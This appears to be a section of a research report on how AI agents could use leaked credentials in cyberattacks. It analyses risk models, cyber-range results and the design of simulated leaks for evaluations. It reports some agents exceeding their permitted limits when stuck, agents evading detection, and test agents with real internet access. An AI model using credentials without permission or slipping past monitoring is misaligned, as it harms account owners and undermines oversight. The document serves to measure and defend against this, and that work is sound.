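A stolen credential adds c(1 − s) to an agent's chance of getting in, where c is the chance that the credential works and s is the chance that the agent gets in without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen credentials work against 20% of targets. They add 18 percentage points for an agent that finds a usable flaw in 10% of targets, but only two points for one that finds a flaw in 90%. The formula assumes that the two chances are independent. If organisations with leaked passwords also tend to have badly maintained software, the credentials add even less.

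Agents that run on the cheap open models criminals use may therefore be among those with the most to gain from stolen credentials. A strong agent might still choose a stolen login over exploiting a software flaw, because logging in looks more like normal activity.

### Evidence from 832 banned accounts

For several reasons, Anthropic's study of banned users is only weak evidence that agents add little to trying passwords and much more to the work that follows. The study, by Guru and colleagues, found that the use of valid accounts was three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group, while credential stuffing was not.

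The 832 users are not a representative sample of criminals, or even of the users that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because the company had enough detail about their activities to match those activities to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Users who did one simple thing and left little trace are probably under-represented. Criminals who ran open models, avoided detection or used a credential-stuffing program without AI don't appear. The study also has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it can't measure how much more these users achieved with it.

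The risk score also makes the result partly circular. Guru and colleagues give the highest weight to moving between machines, copying credentials from a computer and planting back doors on web servers. Users who did these things would score highly almost by definition, and they may well have used valid accounts too. The researchers checked whether users' technical skill drove the ranking by removing it from the score, which changed the order very little, but this doesn't show whether the choice of techniques drove it.

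The "valid accounts" figure also doesn't show that high-risk users got in with leaked credentials, such as those from a breach dump or an infostealer log. Guru and colleagues label the technique T1078.003, which is MITRE's code for local accounts, meaning accounts that exist on a single machine. An intruder often uses such an account after getting in, perhaps with a password taken from that same machine.

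A handful of users could have produced this ratio if the numbers for valid accounts are similar to those for remote logins to other machines. Both techniques belong to the group that was three to five times as common among the highest-risk users, and fewer than 12 of the 832 users asked for help with remote logins.

The study is better evidence of what attackers asked for. Most wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop attack tools. Only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions involved moving between machines. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), so some users who scored high on the rest may have relied on Claude for skills they lacked. Alternatively, skilled attackers may have asked for help only with routine work, which would make them look less dangerous than they were.

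Verizon's figures on AI-assisted attackers don't independently confirm Anthropic's, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the same kind of data. That may be why the two reports' figures are close, with the typical attacker using AI for 15 techniques in Verizon's and 16 in Anthropic's.

### A calculation for defenders

A rough calculation can show how much an agent might add at one organisation. Suppose that 10,000 of its accounts belong to people whose passwords have appeared in old breach dumps. The number of accounts that attackers exploit is then

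10,000 × v × r × [(1 − m) + m × f] × a.

The part in square brackets is the share of accounts that MFA leaves exposed, either because they don't have it or because it fails. The table defines the letters and gives a low and a high case.

| Factor | Low case | High case | Could an agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v: owners who still use the leaked password | 2.3% | 6.9% | No |
| r: those passwords that leak checks leave in use | 48% | 86.5% | No |
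| m: accounts with MFA | 87% | 34% | No |
| f: how often MFA fails against someone with the password | 1.4% | 1.4% | Yes, perhaps to 24% |
| a: accounts within reach that attackers exploit | 42.4% | 42.4% | Yes, to 100% at most |

The values of v are the shares of passwords that researchers found to be current at the University of Chicago and Google. For r, both cases assume that the organisation can recognise 52% of leaked passwords, the share of one large collection that was already in Have I Been Pwned. In the low case, the organisation forces the owners to change those passwords, so r is 48%. In the high case, it only warns the owners, who change 26% of those passwords, as users of Google's browser extension did, so r is 1 − 0.52 × 0.26, or 86.5%.

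The values of m are those Murray and colleagues cite for large and medium-sized companies, treated here as shares of accounts. The failure rate of 1.4% comes from Microsoft's study. The 24% is the rate at which targeted attackers got past text-message codes in Google's study, so using it assumes that an agent could attack every account as effectively as skilled criminals attacked a few. The last factor comes from the University of Chicago, and setting it to 100% assumes that an agent never skips an account because it is too much trouble.

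| Attacker | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program, with a person exploiting the accounts | 7 | 168 |
| Agent that is only better at getting past MFA | 16 | 188 |
| Agent that only exploits more of the accounts | 16 | 397 |
| Agent that does both | 37 | 443 |

Under these assumptions, an agent exploits between 2.6 and 5.6 times as many accounts as the simple program. The increase is proportionally larger at the better-protected organisation, because most of its accounts have MFA and a patient agent gains more by defeating it. But password habits and defences matter more here than whether the attacker has an agent, since the simple program exploits about 25 times as many accounts at the less-protected organisation as at the better-protected one.

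The organisation in the high case would benefit most from extending MFA to every account. Against an agent that does both things, this would cut exploited accounts from 443 to 143. If owners also couldn't be tricked into giving away the second proof, so that the failure rate stayed at 1.4%, the number would fall to about eight.

Several assumptions are doubtful. The formula treats the factors as independent, but people who reuse passwords may be less likely to turn on MFA, which would make the real numbers higher. Google had already reset some leaked passwords before measuring its 6.9%, so the calculation partly counts that defence twice. It also leaves out limits on wrong guesses and checks for unusual logins, both of which would lower the numbers. The Chicago figure of 2.3% includes slightly changed passwords, which attackers exploited at a rate well below 42.4%, so the low case may overstate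 what the simple program achieves and understate the agent's gain.

The calculation also counts only the accounts an attacker gets into. An agent that gets into no more accounts than a simple program could still do more harm in each one, but none of the published measurements used here quantifies that difference.

### Published models of AI cyber risk

Researchers try to estimate that damage with risk models that follow an attack from beginning to end. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a summary of a research workshop, describes two main approaches. One breaks an attack scenario into steps and estimates how AI changes each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to help decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply the second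 approach to phishing.

Murray and colleagues combine the two methods in nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, using the categories in MITRE's catalogue.

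Their most detailed scenario is a ransomware attack on a small company through a flaw in internet-facing software. The table shows their estimates of the chance that the attackers get in once they have found a company with a suitable flaw.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that helps | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| The best of late 2025 | 18% | 66% | 93% |
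| Able to do every task in the chosen hacking tests | 25% | 77% | 92% |

The estimated effect of AI is much smaller than the uncertainty. The AI of late 2025 raises the most likely value by six percentage points, while the range without AI spans 65 points. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the last row is probably closer to the present.

These estimates also suggest how much a stolen login could help attackers. Without AI, the most likely values for the nine uncertain steps give a 6.4% overall chance that the attackers steal and encrypt the company's data. If a working login made entry certain and changed nothing else, that chance would rise to 10.7%. If the login belonged to an administrator, so the attackers could also skip gaining higher privileges, the chance would be about 15%. Attackers would still fail most of the time, because many later steps could stop them. An agent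 that is better at all of those steps could raise the chance of success more than the login does.

In another of the nine scenarios, one to three people with about $10,000 buy stolen logins for a small or medium-sized organisation, steal its data and threaten to publish it. The AI of late 2025 didn't increase the chance that an attack succeeds, but the increase in the number of attacks was one of the two largest in the study. This fits the idea that agents mainly save labour. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attacks per attacker was never the main cause of a change in risk, so much of the growth in attacks probably comes from new people taking up this kind of crime.

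Those estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to play five different experts. Nine human cybersecurity experts assessed the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario, and the model covered the other eight scenarios. When the two methods were compared on ransomware, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Attacks with bought credentials could therefore grow more than the study suggests. The lack of improvement in their success rate may be partly an artefact, because the model tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which could lower the average even when it predicted no real change.

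The uncertainty grows when the factors are multiplied. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the 5th percentile for yearly damage is about $9 million and the 95th is about $1.7 billion, almost 200 times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using them to compare scenarios and see where experts disagree. Their models also leave out any improvements defenders make in response to AI.

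Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to work out when an AI model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. They assume a 10% to 70% chance of initial access, depending on the type of attack. They offer these figures as illustrations and would like to replace them with expert estimates and data from real incidents. Two ways of calculating the success rate of the same complete attack also give answers that differ by a factor of about seven.

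One part of their model covers phishing for credentials and taking over accounts. It assumes that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each, for a total of $80 billion. A 10% success rate may be reasonable for phishing, but it would be far too high for logins from old breaches. Shape Security found that between 0.1% and 2% of those worked on another site. At a 1% success rate, the same number of attempts would cause $8 billion of harm.

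## How capability tests should represent leaked credentials

Risk models need an estimate of how often an AI agent gets into a network, and modellers have mostly relied on expert opinion or illustrative guesses. Tests of AI models could supply better numbers, but the best-known tests provide almost no data on leaked logins because they usually start the agent inside the network or ask it to find a software flaw.

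### Where current tests start

Many tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range simulates a whole network, and the model has to move from one machine to the next.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company with weak defences and is the source of the 32-step results that Anterola and colleagues compiled. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. The goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the model has to steal credentials along the way. The range therefore tests whether an agent can use logins it finds inside a network, but not whether it could have got in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore limits its conclusion to cases "where access to a network has been gained".

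In that evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues report six of ten, perhaps from a later round of testing. The difference could also be chance, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute's ranges assumed initial access because intruders have many ways to get it and the team wanted to know what a model could do next. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but ways of getting access differ greatly in price and in the skill they require, so skipping this step leaves out much of what determines who can attack whom.

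Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December 2026, is much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Its designers followed many recommended security practices and planted no route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

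Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a foothold the institute hadn't intended, but no login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence that an agent can get from a foothold to control of a well-secured network without being given a password. It is weaker evidence that the agent could have broken in from outside, which the institute plans to test separately.

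A smaller exercise, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, comes closer to simulating a stolen login. Staff let several models attack a copy of the institute's research platform that contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, roughly what a thief with a researcher's login would have. One model combined five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 of computing. This was a single success, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would typically spend.

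Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the company's three sets of tests. In the newest, FrontierCyber, a model attacks current software and hardware that contain no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long attack scenarios, and the average success rate on them rose from 27% to 59%. The third set consists of short tasks that each test one skill. Irregular doesn't mention leaked credentials in any of the three, although in one of its older exercises a model helped a dishonest employee, who would already have had a login.

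| Test | Where the agent starts | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside a weakly defended network | It can steal credentials and reach protected data |
| Zero Energy | With an unintended foothold but no login | It can find its own route through a well-secured network |
| AISI's cloud exercise | With an ordinary researcher's access | It can go beyond what one account allows |
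| FrontierCyber | With a real product to attack | It can exploit a software flaw |

### How the starting point changes the meaning of a score

The chance that an agent carries out a complete attack is

e × s,

where e is its chance of getting in and s is its chance of finishing once inside. The Last Ones measures only s. Suppose, with an invented number, that an agent can get into 20% of companies. If it then finishes the attack 30% of the time, it succeeds against 6% of companies. If it always finishes, it succeeds against 20%.

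Once a model always finishes, a test of this kind can't measure further improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to that point, at least on undefended networks, so entry is now the larger unknown. It succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, though that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

Tests that require a software flaw can understate the risk, because an attacker who has an employee's password may not need one. GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the FrontierCyber challenges, but with a stolen password it might still break into companies that use the products in those challenges.

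An exercise by human hackers shows how much credentials can change the outcome of an attack. CISA reports that its SILENTSHIELD team exploited an unpatched web server and took over one part of an organisation's network, but couldn't move into the part that ran Windows because it lacked credentials. The team separately got into the Windows part by phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials there, and soon controlled everything. A test that ended at the web server would have made the organisation look much safer than it was. The credentials came from inside the network, so the exercise doesn't show what an old breach dump would have added.

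### Finding the expensive steps of an attack

Google DeepMind has proposed choosing tests according to the resources an attack takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven phases and looks for bottlenecks, defined as phases that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources. If AI greatly reduces the resources a bottleneck takes, more people can carry out the attack. Savings in a phase that already takes few resources make little difference.

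To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how much work it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. They converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. Preparing the tools was the largest expense, averaging 36% of the total, followed by gathering information about the target, at 19%. Delivering the attack and exploiting a flaw together made up another 18%, much of which an attacker could avoid with a working login.

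These proportions may not apply to ordinary crime, because the researchers chose exceptionally damaging attacks, such as Stuxnet and SolarWinds. Their framework covers seven types of attack, including phishing and exploiting previously unknown flaws, but not intrusion with a stolen login. The use of valid accounts appears only as one technique in a longer list. The researchers used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date.

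The 10% rule is still useful, and recent prices suggest that entry has become a bottleneck. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $168, according to Constantin. Brokers typically charge around $700 for an ordinary account in a company's network, so a criminal who bought a login and then used an agent this cheap would spend about 80% of the total on the login. If the agent could find a working login in a free breach dump instead, the attack would cost about a fifth as much. The comparison is rough, since a simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one, but it suggests that current tests leave out the step where leaked data could save the most money.

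### Designing a simulated leak

A range can represent leaked credentials without containing any real ones. The designers invent a company and its employees, write a breach dump that lists passwords for some of the employees, and decide which of those passwords still work.

The difficult decision is how many of the leaked credentials should work. If every entry belongs to someone with an account at the company, the closest guides are the rates from Google (6.9%) and the University of Chicago (2.3%). If the agent gets an unsorted list, most of the people on it have no account there, and Shape Security's range of 0.1% to 2% is more suitable. A designer who confused the two kinds of list could make the leak ten times more useful than it should be.

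MFA then reduces the number of accounts that a password alone can open. For a company with 300 employees in the leak, the MFA rates that Murray and colleagues cite for large and medium-sized companies would give the following averages.

| Passwords that still work | 87% of accounts have MFA | 34% of accounts have MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.9 accounts | 4.6 accounts |
| 6.9% | 2.7 accounts | 13.7 accounts |

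If the designers chose the working passwords at random for each run, with an average of 0.9 accounts per run that a password alone could open, about four runs in ten would contain no such account. An agent could then fail through bad luck, and a dozen runs wouldn't be enough to separate luck from skill.

A better method is to fix the number of open accounts in each run and combine the results afterwards. The overall success rate is

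P₀S₀ + P₁S₁ + P₂S₂,

where P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the chances that a company has no open account, exactly one, or more than one, and each S is the agent's success rate in that situation. With an average of 0.9 accounts, the three chances are about 41%, 37% and 23%. If an agent succeeded in 10%, 50% and 60% of the corresponding runs (more invented numbers), its overall rate would be about 36%. At a company with an average of 13.7 open accounts, the same runs would give 60%. When someone publishes a better estimate of how many passwords work, the designers can recalculate the result without running the test again.

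The other passwords in the dump should fail for realistic reasons. Some should be old, some should belong to former employees, and some should be wrong altogether, as in the data that Hunt examined. Sorting through them is part of the skill that a test should measure. Ghanem criticises capture-the-flag challenges for having few false leads. Ghanem concedes that such tedious work would bore human players, but it is valuable to test because it shows how models behave.

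Test designers can also plant honeytokens. An agent that tries every credential it finds will soon use one, while a more careful agent might notice that something is wrong. There is no published figure for how many companies use honeytokens, so the fairest approach is to run the test with and without them.

Fresh cookies and software keys need their own test runs. They often get around MFA, and far more of them work than passwords from an old breach, so combining all three in one run would produce a score that doesn't match any real attacker.

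### Comparing runs with and without the leak

A single score can't show what the leaked data contributed, so evaluators need to run several versions of the same test that differ only in what the attacker has.

| Attacker | Starting point | Simulated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Outside the network | No |
| Agent | Outside the network | Yes |
| Simple program, which hands any open account to the agent | Outside the network | Yes |
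| Agent | Foothold inside the network | No |

Comparing the agent's results with and without the leak shows what the leaked data adds. The same agent takes over after login whether the agent or the simple program handles the credentials, so any difference between those results must come from how the credentials were handled. The runs that begin with a foothold show how much of the remaining failure happens after entry.

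These comparisons need more runs than current tests use. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 30% to 60%, a tester needs about 42 runs of each version. At $168 a run, testing two versions would cost about $14,000 in model use, which a government institute or a large AI company can afford.

The test also has to be one the model sometimes fails without leaked data, since the data can't raise a success rate that is already 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a working login could clearly improve its result there. Testers should therefore run these comparisons on weaker models too.

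For a model that always succeeds, the effect of a leak would appear in the cost. The most informative measure is

cost per success = (cost of all runs + cost of the data) ÷ number of successes.

The cost per success includes the money spent on failed runs. If each run costs $168 and three in ten succeed, a success costs $560 on average. Headlines tend to use the fastest run instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. Rodriguez and colleagues' framework would add the time taken, the skill the user needs and how easily the agent can repeat the attack on other targets. Repeatability matters particularly for leaked credentials because an attacker can try the same list against many companies.

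### Adding defenders

Tests without defenders make every attack look easier, but they may also make stolen credentials look less useful than they are. One advantage of a valid login is that it resembles normal activity, which only helps an agent if someone is watching. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for a model. Zero Energy had no security team either.

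Monitoring quality can change a test's result. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. A test report should therefore describe the monitoring in enough detail for readers to compare it with their own.

Testers can simulate a defence without having staff watch every run. They can tell the agent that detection will end the attack, record when each alert goes off, and then count only the successes that came before a defender would have reacted. They can use the same records to work out what would happen if defenders took ten minutes or ten hours to react. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours, so even a slow security team might have stopped the attack if an alert had gone off early enough.

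AI agents also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 51% of the evasion attempts and GPT-6 Astra at 52%, while success at exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. An agent that is good at breaking in but poor at hiding might gain more from a stolen login than its results in an unguarded network suggest.

### Testing whether an agent leaves credentials alone

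Whether an agent can use a stolen credential and whether it would use one without permission need separate tests. Capability tests order the agent to attack, usually with its safeguards switched off, so using every credential in reach is the right behaviour there, though it would be alarming in an agent asked to fix a website.

To test restraint, designers can give the agent a task with clear limits and leave a credential that those limits forbid it to use where it is likely to find it. For example, an agent might have permission to repair one company's payment page and come across a working key to a supplier's system. The agent could ignore the key, report it, check whether it works, or use it to finish the job. Even checking the key means logging in to the supplier's system without permission.

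Some of the tasks should be impossible without the forbidden credential, since OpenAI's agents mostly exceeded their limits when they were stuck. The instructions should range from an explicit ban to a vague description of the job, because an agent might obey a ban but fail to infer an unstated limit.

Testers should use only the runs in which the agent found the leaked credential to calculate how often it uses the credential without permission. Counting all runs would make an agent that rarely looks around seem more trustworthy than it is. Testers also need a second set of runs in which the agent has permission to use the credential. An agent that still doesn't use it may not know how, and its restraint in the other runs would then be weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

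OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a new model before the company's own staff use it. A capability test that includes leaked credentials could make a difference at that stage. Testers should measure an agent's behaviour both with and without the commercial product's safeguards and instructions.

The supplier in this example must be fictional, like the company. CyberScoop reports that AISI's agents did not have to escape their test environment to act against real people, because they already had internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests before resuming most of its testing. Simulated versions of code-sharing sites and email services would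 let an agent break the rules without harming anyone.

### Why tests shouldn't use real leaked data

Logging in to someone's account without permission is a crime in many countries, even if only to check whether a password works. An AI developer that let an agent try real leaked passwords on real services would be carrying out the attack it wanted to measure. An account's owner could give permission, but the service might also have to agree, and a developer could not ask the owners of millions of accounts.

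Holding the data also raises legal problems. An email address next to a password is personal information under European data protection law, which requires testers to have a lawful reason to process it and to protect it adequately. Sending the data to a commercial model would pass it to another company, and copies could remain in the records of each run. Buying fresh data would also fund the people who stole it.

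The main argument for using real data is that it is already public, so one more copy does little more harm. Researchers have also learned nearly everything they know about password reuse from real breach dumps, through studies such as those by Thomas, Wang, Nisenoff and their colleagues. But Google and the University of Chicago could compare the leaked passwords with their own records, so they didn't need to break into anyone's account, and they could protect the people affected by resetting their passwords. Someone testing an AI model can rarely check leaked passwords against their own records or reset them.

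A simulated company in a cyber range accepts only the passwords its designers set up, so a real person's password would work no better there than an invented one. But if an agent reached the internet by mistake, it could use the real password to get into that person's account.

A company testing its own defences has more freedom, but it can still avoid exposing its employees' passwords. It could count how many of their current passwords appear in known leaks, make them change those passwords, and put the same number of invented ones into a copy of its network. The test would then include a realistic number of working logins without showing the agent a password that an employee might also use at a bank.

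### Objections to invented credentials

Invented credential dumps may be too tidy. Real dumps contain duplicates, misspelled addresses and passwords that follow personal habits, and people find this variety hard to imitate. Having a language model write the dump could be worse, because another model might guess its passwords unusually easily. Designers can instead copy the statistics of real leaks, such as how often entries repeat and how people alter an old password, without copying any entries.

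The details also need to fit the rest of the simulated company. Ghanem notes that automatically generated ranges tend to lose connections between parts of a network, such as a document in one part that reveals how another works. In a real leak, an old password might hint at the project its owner worked on. An agent that is good at spotting such hints couldn't demonstrate that skill in a range where every name and password is random.

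The calculation for 300 employees treats password reuse and MFA as unrelated, although people who reuse passwords may be less likely to turn on MFA. In some runs, the designers could give MFA mainly to employees who don't reuse passwords, to test how much this matters. If the results barely change, the simpler assumption is good enough.

A test that reports one number can fairly be criticized for letting its designers decide the outcome when they choose how many passwords work. This criticism is weaker if the testers publish the agent's success rate for each number of accounts the passwords open, because readers can then apply whatever rate of working passwords they find plausible. Readers will need that option because the published rates are old and differ widely.

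A model may also realise that the data is fake and behave differently. The safest web addresses for a simulated company end in ".example" or ".test", which nobody can register, but they make the test obvious. An ordinary-looking name is more convincing but riskier, because it may already belong to a real website, as the name of Irregular's made-up company did. Testers can use ordinary names if they register them first and cut the simulated network off from the internet, so that the agent can't reach real systems whether or not it thinks the simulation is real.
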